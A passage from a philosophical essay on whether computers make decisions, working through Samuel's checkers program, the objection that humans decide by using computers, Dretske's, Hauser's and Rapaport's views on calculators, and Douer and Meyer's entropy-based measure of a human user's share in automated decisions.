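Arthur Samuel published a reply in *Science* that September and called it a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions are those of the human programmer, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from these by the programmer's rules. He said that anyone who thinks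 otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel, who wrote the program that Moor uses as his paradigm of a deciding computer, believed that the intentions in it were his own. He was discussing intentions and the will, not decisions in Moor's broad sense, which nobody had yet defined. But if deciding is forming an intention, as Mele holds, Samuel's view implies that his program never decided on a move.

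In a 1960 newspaper headline reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, IBM's experts promised that electronic brains were no threat to man's place in the world. IBM sold computers and had reason to say so, but Samuel seems to have believed it. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified, long after Wiener's death. He also quoted an earlier paper in which Wiener had denied that the danger of machines lay in any independent will. Wiener's 1960 article does not depend on such a will either. Wiener argued that makers lose foresight and control, and Samuel answered that machines have no purposes of their own. Both could be right, and it remains open whether Samuel had decided on a move that he did not foresee.

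### Who chose move B?

Samuel's 1959 paper explains how the program changed its weights. The program scored each position twice, first directly from the features on the board and then by looking several moves ahead. Samuel treated the second score as more reliable because it took account of what could happen next. If looking ahead raised a position's score from 2 to 6, the direct score had been too low. Over many positions, the program gave more weight to features that tended to be favourable when the direct score was too low, and less to features that tended to be unfavourable in those cases.

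Samuel had two versions of the program play each other. One adjusted its weights during the game and the other kept its weights fixed. When the adjusting version won, the fixed version copied its weights. If the adjusting version kept losing, the program drastically changed that version's weights. The program also used only 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and replaced those that proved least useful.

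Suppose this kind of play has changed the weights in the earlier invented example, so that piece advantage now counts for 1 instead of 4, and mobility for 4 instead of 1.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Piece advantage | Mobility | Score with weights 4 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 − 8 = −7 |
| A | second | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 + 12 = 12 |
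| B | first | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| B | second | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 + 4 = 3 |

The worst case is now −7 after A and 2 after B, so the program plays B, which it would have rejected before.

(Samuel in fact kept the weight of piece advantage fixed, so that the program would always try to get ahead in pieces. This makes no difference to the example, because only the ratio of the weights matters. If a piece stays at 4 and mobility has the weight *m*, the worst case near the turning point is 4 − 2*m* after A and *m* − 4 after B. The program switches to B once *m* passes 8/3, or about 2.7.)

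Nobody chose the new weights, and Samuel had not already decided on B. If someone had shown him the board and asked for "his" move, he would have had to run the program or do its sums by hand to find the answer.

Samuel could call B a subsidiary intention because he wanted the program to win, he wrote the rules by which it looks for winning weights, and B follows from them. But if the program had played different games, the weight on mobility might have ended up at 2, and the program would have played A. Samuel's instructions would have been the same, so they can't by themselves explain why the program played B.

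Someone who holds that the programmer decided can reply that Samuel chose the method for choosing the weights. That is true, however much the program learns. Turing compared the rules of a learning machine to the Constitution of the United States, since some of them stay in force while the machine changes others. Wiener described further levels, such as working out how much of the past is worth learning from. A person may have laid down something at each level, but the higher the level, the more general that thing is and the less it tells us about move B. Samuel decided how his program would learn, but it doesn't follow that he decided what it would do with what it had learned.

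It would also be odd for Samuel to play against his own program if he had already decided its moves, because he would be playing both sides. People do play checkers against themselves, but then they know what the other side is planning. Samuel had to wait for the machine to move, and he wrote in 1959 that it could learn to play a better game than its author.

None of this shows that the program decided on B. Perhaps nobody did, just as nobody decides where a river will run. The claim that Samuel decided is much weaker than it looked, but a critic can still deny that the program decided if he has another reason, such as its lack of consciousness.

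### Rules and cases

Even when a program doesn't learn, the argument that its programmer has already decided equates choosing a rule with deciding every case under it. The law usually distinguishes the two. A legislature may set a maximum sentence of ten years for burglary, and a judge may then sentence a particular burglar to three. The judge, not the legislature, decided on three years, even though she is bound by a statute she didn't write.

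A defender of the argument will choose a stricter rule, such as a fine of £100 for every driver caught at more than ten miles an hour over the limit. An official only has to read the speed and send the letter. The legislature still didn't decide to fine any particular driver, since its members didn't know who would be caught. But the official had nothing to weigh, so at most he made a decision in the narrow sense.

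The clerk with her scorecard is in much the same position, and so is a lending program that applies a scorecard people wrote. The argument is strongest in these cases, because the people who designed the scorecard compared ways of treating applicants, and nobody compares anything afterwards. It is natural to say that the designers decided how to treat people like the refused applicant.

Samuel's program also followed a strict rule, since "play the move whose worst outcome scores highest" usually allows only one answer. But applying this rule requires finding the moves and comparing them, whereas the official can send out fines without comparing anything. In Moor's broad sense, deciding consists of finding options and evaluating them, so whoever or whatever applies a rule like Samuel's is still deciding, even when the rule allows only one answer.

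A passage in *The Best of Creative Computing* (Creative Computing, 1977) makes a similar point about programs. It says that if a computer ever thinks or learns, it will do so because of its program, but that the program needn't produce stereotyped behaviour. The program can make what the computer does depend heavily on the task and on signs of progress, and it can diagnose its own failures. The passage adds that this doesn't mean the programmer can accurately predict what such a program will do.

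That warning applies even more to trained models. The developers of a language model choose how to train it, but they don't choose the numbers that training produces. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an applicant explains that her income fell because she gave up work for a year to nurse her father. The model recommends refusing the loan. The developers may never have considered whether a year of nursing should count against a borrower, and the bank may have no policy on it, in which case only the model could have weighed that year.

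Often no single programmer made the decision either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people now tend to act within systems that spread tasks over many human and technical components, which makes it harder to identify who or what is responsible for a result. Samuel could say "my program", but a trained model reflects the work of its developers, the people who rated its answers and many writers who never knew they were contributing.

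Unpredictability alone proves little, since nobody can predict a roulette wheel either. And if developers train a model until it reliably refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, they have decided on that refusal in advance, and the model's part is closer to the official's. Turing made a similar distinction. In a passage quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he says that one could easily arrange a machine's experiences to give it a form intended beforehand, but that this would be gross cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". So the programmer has a strong claim to a decision if she aimed at that particular result, but a weak one if she aimed only at a machine that would give good answers in general.

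### Setting the goal

Someone who accepts all this may still say that people decide because they set the goals. Samuel told his program to win at checkers, and the bank told its program to lend profitably. On this view, the machine only calculates how to reach those goals.

But people who choose the means to someone else's goal normally count as deciding. If a board tells a manager to cut costs and she closes the Leeds branch, the decision to close it was hers, and the board may even oppose the closure. Wiener describes an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it has filled his warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. The owner chose the goal and may deserve the loss, but he hardly decided to make six months' worth of unsaleable bottles. Wiener advised being quite sure that the purpose put into the machine is the one we really want and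 not a "colorful imitation of it".

Moor also wants people to set the goals, but for a different reason. He would never let computers decide our basic goals and values, such as human life, happiness, less suffering and the search for truth, or how to rank them. We judge every other decision by these values, and because they are basic, we have nothing further to judge them by. If a computer changed them, it might promote the welfare of computers over ours, or treat inconsistency as a sign of good reasoning, and we would no longer have a standard for calling this a mistake. Moor thinks we would lose little by this ban, because people rarely change their basic values.

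Moor's rule that computers "should never" set the goals implies that they might otherwise do so. The fallback requires that people always set the goals, in enough detail for the decision to be theirs. If Moor's rule is needed, the fallback isn't automatically true.

### Johnson's objection

Deborah Johnson, a computer ethicist at the University of Virginia, denies that anyone could follow the rule. In 2006 she argued that computers take part in moral action without being moral agents. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025), she disputes several of Moor's arguments and holds that computers cannot be kept from choosing human values and goals, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision making.

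If she is right, Moor's division of labour fails, because people can't first settle the values and then hand over the remaining decisions as if they involved none.

Checkers is an easy case for the division because everything in the game serves one undisputed goal, winning. A checkers program that learns how much mobility is worth is estimating how much mobility helps it win, and its record can show that the estimate is wrong. Most decisions that affect people serve several goals, and the weights given to those goals are not estimates of anything.

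A hypothetical bank has 1,000 loan applicants. It earns £500 on each repaid loan and loses £4,000 on each default. It asks a program to choose between two cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Loans granted | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | 30 | 570 × £500 − 30 × £4,000 = £165,000 |
| 550 | 500 | 15 | 485 × £500 − 15 × £4,000 = £182,500 |

The program picks a cut-off of 550, which earns £17,500 more than 500 but refuses another 100 people, 85 of whom would have repaid. If avoiding each of those 85 undeserved refusals was worth more than about £206 to the bank (17,500 ÷ 85), the cut-off should have been 500. The program's choice in effect gives avoiding them a value of zero. The manager may reply that he never meant that, and this may be true, because he only asked for a profitable cut-off and unfair refusals didn't come up.

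The programmer could try to put everything he cares about into the goal. But he would have to think of all of it beforehand and give each thing a weight, and he probably doesn't have those weights. Or he could tell a language model, in ordinary words, to lend responsibly. The model would then have to interpret "responsibly" in each case, and so settle how far to protect a poor applicant from debt and how far to give her a chance. Even goals that sound definite need some interpretation. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. The paper reports Totschnig's argument that this goal supplies no completely objective measure, since the machine would still need some understanding of what counts as a paper clip.

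Moor has a partial answer. He wanted to stop computers from changing values, and a program that works out what responsible lending means in a given case is only applying one. None of the bank's choices threatens anyone's belief that suffering is bad, so this distinction protects his list of basic goals fairly well.

It does less for the priorities among those goals, which Moor also reserved to people. Every cut-off sets a priority between the bank's profit and an applicant's hardship. Moor could reply that a computer may set such priorities as long as people can see and overrule them. This is practical with a scorecard, because the manager can read the weights and change them. A trained model has no line that shows how much an undeserved refusal counts, so the manager would have to infer this from thousands of the model's recommendations.

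## The objection that humans decide and computers are only used

A manager who can't read the model's priorities may still insist that the bank decides on its loans. He can argue that the bank bought the model, can go back to clerks whenever it likes, and uses the model to decide much as it once used scorecards. He can argue this without having foreseen any particular refusal and without a theory of consciousness. The last objection Moor considered was the same, that only humans make decisions and they use computers to do it.

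Written out in full, the objection has three premises.

1. Whenever a computer yields a decision, some human is using it to decide.
2. Whoever uses something to make a decision makes that decision.
3. If a user makes a decision by means of something, that thing does not also make it.
4. So whenever a computer yields a decision, a human makes it and the computer does not.

The third premise, the exclusivity premise, is easy to overlook because people seldom state it. Without it, the argument shows at most that humans make decisions when they use computers, and the computers could be making them too. The first premise depends partly on how much people really do when a computer gives them an answer, but the argument has problems even if we grant that premise.

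### The president and the treaty

Moor replies with the example of the president of the United States. Many people may have the ability to make the president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, which comes from an election under the Constitution. We use the president to make decisions, and this, Moor writes, "is compatible with the president being a decision maker". He says that we can also delegate decisions to computers, and that using them in this way is compatible with their being decision makers.

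Suppose voters elect a president to decide matters such as treaties, and she signs one that limits fishing. The voters are using her to decide. If whoever uses something to decide makes the decision, then the voters decided to sign the treaty, and the exclusivity premise implies that the president did not. But she read the drafts, sent one back, listened to advisers who disagreed with each other, and signed. If she didn't decide, it is hard to think of anyone who ever has. An objector who says the voters decided therefore has to give up the exclusivity premise.

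The objector would do better not to credit the voters with the decision to sign the treaty. Most of them had never heard of it. Suppose that 55 percent of them voted for the leader who signed it and 60 percent are against fishing limits. It would be strange to say that the voters decided to sign something that most of them oppose. They decided who would make decisions about treaties, and she decided to sign this one. Similarly, a woman who lets her husband choose a restaurant has decided that he will choose, but she hasn't chosen the restaurant.

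This counts against the second premise, that users make the decisions, but it lets the objector protect the exclusivity premise. If the voters never decided on the treaty, the president's case is not one in which a user and the thing used both make the same decision. Moor doesn't consider this answer, and it is correct as far as it goes. But an objector who gives it can no longer infer "the bank decided" from "the bank used the program". He has to show separately, for each refusal, that someone at the bank made the decision.

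The exclusivity premise has other counterexamples. When a loan officer considers an application and refuses it, the bank refuses it through her, and she also decides to refuse it. The objector may answer that "the bank's decision" is only a manner of speaking and that she alone decided. But someone who says that the bank, and not the program, refused an applicant can hardly give that answer, since no loan officer handled that application.

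### Coins, guide dogs and advisers

A president is a person with an office, so her case might be special. Other things that people use to decide give mixed results.

When two friends toss a coin to settle who drives home, the coin selects one of them but doesn't compare the options. The exclusivity premise correctly implies that the coin doesn't decide, but it attributes this to the friends' use of the coin. A coin that rolls off a shelf in an empty house doesn't decide either, even though nobody is using it, because it also compares nothing.

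A shopkeeper wants to know whether she can afford a freezer for £720. She has taken £2,300 and owes £1,640, and her calculator gives the difference as £660, so she doesn't buy it. The shopkeeper made the decision about the freezer, but the calculator had a different task, which was to subtract 1,640 from 2,300. When a user and a tool have different tasks, we can't infer from the user's decision whether the tool could have made one.

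A blind man at a kerb tells his guide dog to go forward. A car is coming, and the dog stays where it is, because trainers teach guide dogs to disobey commands that would lead their owners into danger. The man is using the dog to decide when it is safe to cross. The second premise therefore implies that he decided to stay at the kerb, even though he had just told the dog to go forward. It is more natural to say that the dog decided, at least in a simple way. The dog holds no office, so an objector can't explain this case by the special position of presidents.

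Someone who hires an expert may still make the decision herself, or may leave it to the expert. One investor asks an adviser which of two funds to buy, listens to his reasons and buys the one he didn't recommend. She made that decision herself. Another investor lets her adviser buy whatever he thinks best and finds out in January what he bought. The adviser chose those funds, although she had chosen him. Both investors used an adviser, so knowing that someone used one isn't enough to know who decided.

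Cheating at games is also an awkward case for the second premise. Suppose a checkers player has a friend in the next room run Samuel's program and signal its moves to her. When the organisers disqualify her, she protests that she used the program to decide on her moves, so the decisions were hers. The objector has to agree with her, though he might add that she broke the rules by using a forbidden aid, as a runner on drugs does. But the runner still does his own running, while the cheat can't explain any of her moves and would have played a blunder just as readily if her friend had misread the screen. She decided to copy, and perhaps she decided in the narrow sense each time she put a piece down, but she did none of the comparing of moves.

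### What the reply leaves unproved

The fact that people use computers to decide isn't evidence either way about whether computers themselves decide. People use presidents to decide, and presidents do make decisions, but people also use coins, which don't. There may still be other reasons to doubt that computers decide.

Moor goes a little further than his example allows when he says we can "similarly" delegate decisions to computers. Delegating a decision means giving it to someone or something that can make it. A couple who flip a coin to choose between a holiday in Crete and one in Cornwall have not really delegated the choice, because a coin can't compare the two. They have stopped choosing and accepted whatever comes up. A bank that installs a lending program may have done either. It has delegated its decisions only if the program can find and evaluate options.

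Moor's comparison with the president is meant to show only that being used doesn't take away an ability to decide. To show that a computer has this ability, he relies on Samuel's checkers program, which he discusses before this objection. If that program has no ability to decide, the comparison does not help his case.

### If "use" has two meanings

One can object that nobody uses a president the way people use a hammer. She understands the job, has her own purposes, and can resign or refuse to do what the voters want. On this view, Moor has refuted a claim about using people, but the original objection was about using tools. This complaint is fair, but it weakens the original objection more than it weakens Moor's argument.

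If using something to decide just means relying on it to settle a matter, then people use presidents, loan officers, dogs, coins and computers. The exclusivity premise is then false, because the loan officer decides too. The objector can avoid this by taking "use" to mean use as a mere instrument, which makes no decision of its own. This makes the exclusivity premise true by definition, but the first premise becomes the claim that whenever a computer yields a decision, it is a mere instrument and makes no decision of its own. That is the conclusion, so nobody who doubted it would grant the premise. An objector who takes "use" loosely in the first premise and strictly in the third will seem to have a sound argument, but only because the word has changed its meaning.

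He might look for a meaning between these two, strong enough to exclude presidents but not so strong that it assumes the conclusion.

| To use something to decide is to ... | Do people always use computers this way? | Does it follow that the thing doesn't decide? |
|---|---|---|
| rely on it to settle a matter | Plausibly | No, since loan officers decide |
| guide it at every step, like a pen | No, since lending programs run unattended | Probably |
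| employ something that people made for the purpose | Usually | Not without a further argument |
| employ something with no purposes or understanding | Plausibly, though philosophers dispute it | Only if deciding takes purposes or understanding |
| employ something that makes no decision itself | Only if computers never decide | Yes, by definition |

A pen is clearly an instrument, because the writer's hand produces every stroke. If people controlled computers that closely, there would be little reason to credit computers with decisions. But the applicant was refused without any employee handling her application.

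People make computers to serve them, which seems a more promising reason to deny that computers decide. It distinguishes computers from presidents, and perhaps from dogs, although some dogs are bred to be guides. But why something was made doesn't determine whether it can make decisions. If a couple had a child so that someone could run the family farm, she would still decide what to plant, like any other farmer.

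The objector does best to define an instrument as something with no purposes or understanding of its own. This definition doesn't assume the conclusion, and many people would accept that computers fit it. But it makes the fact that people use computers irrelevant. A machine without purposes or understanding would fail to decide even if nobody were using it, and a guide dog, which has purposes, can decide while someone is using it. The objection has become the argument that deciding requires intention, and it is exactly as strong as that argument. A follower of Searle can consistently accept it, as long as he doesn't count our use of computers as an extra reason.

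### Why only one of them might decide

One better argument for the exclusivity premise is that to decide a matter is to settle it, and a matter gets settled only once. Deciding differs in this way from calculating, since two people can each work out the same sum. Once the president has signed the treaty, nobody else can decide whether to sign it. So if the manager settled that the applicant would get no loan, there was nothing left for the program to settle.

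Joint decisions are an obvious difficulty for the rule that each decision has only one decision maker, since a couple who buy a house together both decide to buy it. Perhaps the objector can treat the couple as one decision maker with two members. A worse difficulty is that the rule can also exclude the human. If only one of them can settle the matter, and the program settled it while the manager was asleep, then the manager didn't decide. The objector needs some further reason to pick the human every time.

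Ordinary talk about tools seems to support this objection. If a woman digs a hole with a spade, we say that she dug it, even though the spade cut the soil. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske (1986) starts from this kind of contrast to argue that computers do not think. He distinguishes the actions that agents perform with instruments from the operations that the instruments themselves perform. On this view, when a shopkeeper subtracts with a calculator, the shopkeeper does the subtracting and the calculator only carries out its internal operations.

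The distinction between using an instrument to do something and the instrument doing it is sound, and people who think computers can decide should accept it. We can't infer that a calculator subtracts just because someone subtracts with it, or that a coin weighs the options because someone tosses it to decide. But an instrument can sometimes do what its user does. A shepherd herds sheep with a dog, and the dog herds them too. The objector has to show that deciding with a computer is like digging with a spade rather than herding with a dog.

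### Who supplies the meaning

Dretske also gives a reason for the difference. He argues that computers don't even do arithmetic; they manipulate electrical impulses to which humans have assigned numerical meanings. Symbols are information, he says, only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them.

A simple circuit shows how much people contribute. It has two inputs, and its output is at a high voltage only when both inputs are. Someone has to say which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0 before the output can be read as a number.

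| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If we read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, the circuit always gives the smaller of the two numbers, but if we swap the labels, it always gives the larger. Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is right. So it seems that people find the smaller number by using the circuit, which by itself only changes voltages.

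This is probably the best defence of the exclusivity premise. It explains why attributing an activity to the user would rule out attributing it to the instrument. The user and the instrument don't share the work of comparing two numbers, because everything that makes the work a comparison comes from the user. Likewise, one could say that everything that makes an output a refusal comes from the bank.

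But a lending program differs from the bare circuit because its output determines what happens to the applicant. Suppose a high voltage releases the money and a low voltage sends the refusal. If everybody at the bank began to read "high" as "refuse", they would be wrong, because applicants with a high output would still get their loans.

It takes people, with their contracts and currencies, to make a transfer of money count as a loan. It also takes other people to make the president's signature count as approval of a treaty, yet she still decides to sign it. Dretske could answer that the signature means something to her, whereas the output means nothing to the program. That may be right, but then his argument depends on what the symbols mean to the machine, and it would apply equally to a calculator that nobody was using. It gives a reason to doubt that computers decide, but that reason doesn't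 depend on our using them.

Under Dretske's later theory of agency, too, whether someone is using a thing makes no difference to whether it acts. As Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, behaviour is an action if an inner state that tracks some feature of the world has come to cause it through learning, partly because the state tracks that feature. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition, and so does a guide dog that learns to stop for cars, whoever is holding its harness. Butlin argues that AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label photographs, also meets it, but he takes this as a sign that the theory demands too little, since AlexNet has no goals. Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, but his reason was that nothing artificial can be a product of learning, not that people use machines.

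### The calculator that calculates

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, the American philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) argues that calculating is thinking, that his pocket calculator, Cal, calculates, and that Cal therefore thinks. The second claim is the one that matters for the exclusivity premise, because if Cal calculates, a person and her calculator can both do the same sum.

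Opponents have taken even this modest claim seriously. Hauser quotes Dretske (1985), in *Machines and the mental*, on the fear that if a machine can really add, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". Hauser reports that, in Dretske's view, machines lack a causal connection between their symbols and the things the symbols stand for. The sight or sound of a dog can prompt a person to think about dogs, but a computer can store the sentence "dogs are animals" without any dog having caused it to.

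Hauser thinks this argument would wrongly imply that some people don't understand their own words. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. The deafblind author Helen Keller wrote books, and it would be absurd to say that most of the words in them meant nothing to her. Hauser allows that a speaker may need some contact with the world before any of her words mean anything, but he doesn't accept that she needs separate contact for each word.

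Numbers make the requirement even harder to apply, because nobody can see or touch the number two. Hauser says that using the numeral "2" properly might, at most, require being able to count pairs of things. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her own breaths. If that is enough, he thinks Cal's ability to count key presses, or how many times it repeats a step, is also enough.

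William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, commented on the essay at a conference in Chicago in 1991. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005) includes the original essay, his comments and Hauser's answer. Rapaport objects that Cal can't count key presses, because it is only a pocket calculator. But he thinks Cal has another kind of connection, since it links the numerals on its buttons and display to states of its wiring that serve as the numbers, and the plus sign to the operation of adding.

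He concedes that those inner states could be called numerals too. If so, Cal only links some symbols with others, and Dretske could say that it has got no closer to numbers. The reply also works much better for numbers than for wages. For the purposes of calculation, perhaps anything that behaves like a two in sums is a two, but an income of £31,000 involves much more than behaving like one in a formula.

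Rapaport also discusses the objection that the person using Cal does the calculating, not Cal. He notes that one might say this of an abacus, where only the person and the beads together do the sum. He rejects it for Cal because he thinks that whatever carries out a procedure for calculating is calculating. If he followed Cal's procedure himself, he would be calculating, so Cal is too. An abacus differs from Cal because its beads stay where they are until somebody moves them.

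Rapaport also credits the user with adding. He considers a woman who never learned to add but knows which calculator buttons to press, and who gets 11 when she enters 2 + 9. He says that she is adding, although she could truthfully say that she doesn't know how to add. On his view, the user adds by means of the calculator, and the calculator adds too. If he is right about both, the arithmetic version of the exclusivity premise is implausible. But he hesitates over the woman, and wonders whether it might be better to say only that some adding is going on.

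Rapaport's argument is weakest in its principle that whatever carries out a procedure for calculating is calculating. Dretske would say that Cal's currents amount to such a procedure only because we interpret them that way, and Rapaport doesn't argue against this. But the principle rightly makes whether Cal calculates depend on what happens inside Cal, regardless of who presses the buttons.

Dietrich reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. A person might use a calculator as a doorstop, he says, but that doesn't make calculators doorstops. He compares two devices that people could use to multiply. Given 4 × 7, the first adds up four sevens, while the second looks up 28 in a grid of stored answers. Dietrich holds that only the first device multiplies, because somebody had to work out every product in the grid beforehand. He admits that he would feel driven to call both devices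 multipliers if no test could distinguish them.

Some lending programs only look up decisions a person has already made. If a manager writes a list of people who are to get no loans, and a program checks each applicant's name against it, the manager made the decisions. The exclusivity premise gives the right answer here because he had already decided about everyone on the list. Other programs score applicants nobody has considered, so there is no earlier decision for them to look up.

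The border between the two kinds is hard to draw. Rapaport imagines a calculator that can only add, then one that can only add 2 and 3, and then a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on the front and "5" on the back, which he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He is tempted to put the boundary between devices that run programs and things that just sit there, such as cards and books. But Dietrich denies that his grid device multiplies, even though it runs a program. A bank could print "refuse" on a card and turn it over for every applicant. Both philosophers would presumably agree that the card decides nothing, and they could say so without mentioning that the bank was using it.

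None of this makes Cal a decision maker. Hauser quotes a dictionary that lists deciding as one of many kinds of thinking, and he claims only that Cal does at least one kind. Rapaport accepts that Cal thinks in a minimal sense, but says that thinking in the full sense requires all or most of our mental abilities. Hauser replies that there is only one sense. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, he says, but both contain water in the same sense. If deciding is like this, Samuel's checkers program and the president both decide, though she does far more of it. One could still doubt that the program decides at all. Hauser's comparison can't settle that, because it assumes that the glass contains some water.

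### Designer, artifact and user

In her 2006 account of computers in moral action, Deborah Johnson holds that when people act with an artifact, the artifact's own intentionality and efficacy (its power to bring things about) are part of the action, and that the artifact gets both from its designer. On her account, the designer, the artifact and the user all contribute to the action, and moral evaluation should cover all three. In the bank's case, these would be the people who built the program, the program, and the bank.

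This could help the objector if it meant that a computer is only ever part of something that humans do, since a part needn't do what the whole does. A steering wheel is part of a system that drives, but the wheel itself doesn't drive. Some parts do what the whole does, though. No juror can convict a thief alone, yet each juror on the jury that convicts him decides that he is guilty. So being one of three components doesn't show that the program makes no decision. Whether it makes one depends on whether it contributes in the way a juror does or in the way a steering wheel does.

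Johnson is also writing about moral agency, which requires more than deciding does. Her account is compatible with the claim that computers don't decide, but doesn't imply it.

Johnson's account may even give the artifact a larger role than the objector would like. Rapaport mentions that on many pocket calculators one can enter a number, press × and then press = repeatedly to get its powers. With 3, this gives 9, 27, 81 and so on. Often no manual describes this, and the designers may never have intended it, but it follows from how they built the machine. A user who finds the trick by accident gets a result that neither she nor the designers had planned, and explaining it requires looking at how the calculator works. The same will be true of many refusals by a trained lending model. A manager who says that the bank decides and merely uses the program leaves out two of Johnson's three components.

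## How much of the decision the human user makes

Suppose the bank's manager responds by putting a person back into the process. An employee now has to look at each of the model's recommendations and confirm it before a letter goes out. The objection from use assumes that whenever a computer yields a decision, some human is using it to decide, and that now looks true at this bank. But if the employee confirms every recommendation, it is hard to say what part of the decision is hers.

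### Predicting the user from the system

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of how much the user contributes to a result. It depends, in effect, on how well someone who knew only the system's output could predict what the user did. The user contributed nothing if the output was enough to predict the action every time, and the result was entirely the user's if the output didn't help at all.

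They measure this uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47, and a coin with two heads has none. If X is what the user does and Y is what the system recommends, the user's share is

share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) ÷ H(X)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the user's action that remains once we know the recommendation, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the action and the recommendation together.

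Suppose the model recommends refusing half of the applicants. If the employee always follows it, nothing remains uncertain once we know the recommendation, so her share is 0. If she overrides it at random one time in ten, half of the applicants still get loans, so H(X) is still 1. But someone who knows the recommendation can now be only 90 percent sure of what she did:

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

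Her share is therefore about 0.47, although she agrees with the model nine times in ten. The same calculation gives other employees these shares:

| What the employee does | Her share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 0 |
| Overrides it at random 2% of the time | 0.14 |
| Overrides it at random 10% of the time | 0.47 |
| Overturns 10% of refusals and never an approval | 0.24 |
| Ignores the model and tosses a coin | 1 |
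| Always does the opposite of what the model recommends | 0 |

An employee who decides by tossing a coin gets the maximum score without considering any applicant. One who always does the opposite of what the computer recommends scores zero, although she changes every result. One who overturns a tenth of the refusals scores 0.24, whether she chose them by reading the files or at random.

The full version of the formula takes as known both the recommendation and everything the system recorded about the case. Suppose an employee works from the same file as the model and always overturns the refusal of anyone who gave up work to nurse a parent. Her share is 0, because someone who knew the file and her habits could predict her every time. If she overturned refusals at random, her share would be higher. The formula therefore measures a kind of influence on the result, but it is a poor guide to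 whether anybody deliberated.

The human's share of a decision does not depend on who has the last word. In Douer and Meyer's main example, a weapon picks out targets for an operator, who can hold fire on a target it picked or fire on one it didn't. Her choice alone determines whether the weapon fires, yet Douer and Meyer find that the human share in such systems is often low.

### Students who should have copied the machine

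Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the share of a decision that people ought to make with the share they do make in a laboratory experiment. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors whose job was to accept sound items and reject defective ones. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green square showed how an automatic classifier had labelled the item. Forty percent of the items were defective. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a sound item and lost two for accepting a defective one. (The paper misprints the last step of the formula, with H(X) in the numerator instead of H(Y).)

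For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that an ideal player without help would have been right about 69 percent of the time. For the other half, that figure would have been about 87 percent. Every student worked with two classifiers, one right 69 percent of the time and the other 87 percent, and judged 100 items with each, the first 50 for practice.

| Ideal player's accuracy without help | Classifier's accuracy | Ideal player's share | Students' average share |
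|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The large gap is in the second row, where students had the hard rectangles and the good classifier. They should have left nearly all of the decision to the classifier, but they kept almost half of it. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Their larger share made their decisions worse, so the share does not measure how useful a person is either.

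A second experiment, with 30 students who all had the hard rectangles, produced much the same result. The students' average share of the decision was 43 percent, and the ideal was 12. These students also used another classifier that was just as good at telling the items apart but had a different setting. It caught 99.6 percent of the defects but also flagged 65 percent of the sound items. With this classifier, the ideal share rose to 73 percent and the students' average to 85. The students were no better at judging the rectangles than before, but the new setting reflected a different view of which mistakes matter. A user has more to contribute when the system is set for priorities she doesn't share. The bank's manager would be in that position if he cared about undeserved refusals and his program didn't take them into account.

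The students with the hard rectangles overrated their skill compared with the good classifier's, but when students rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale, the ratings matched the measured shares well, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six combinations of student and classifier. This means that students could tell where they had contributed more, but a student with a share of 46 percent might still have guessed 20 or 70. Their ratings also depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on what they had actually contributed.

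The students, most of them engineering undergraduates, learned immediately whether each answer was right. A loan officer doesn't learn whether her refusals were right, so she may know her own share of the decision less well. The measure can't be used to find her share of a particular refusal, because it is an average over many cases, and Douer and Meyer say that it does not deal with single past events.

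### Would she act differently?

Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin whenever the laboratory reports a certain infection. Anyone who has seen the report can predict the prescription, so her share of the decision is 0. Most people would still say that she, not the laboratory, decides on the treatment. One reason is that she would prescribe something else if penicillin stopped working.

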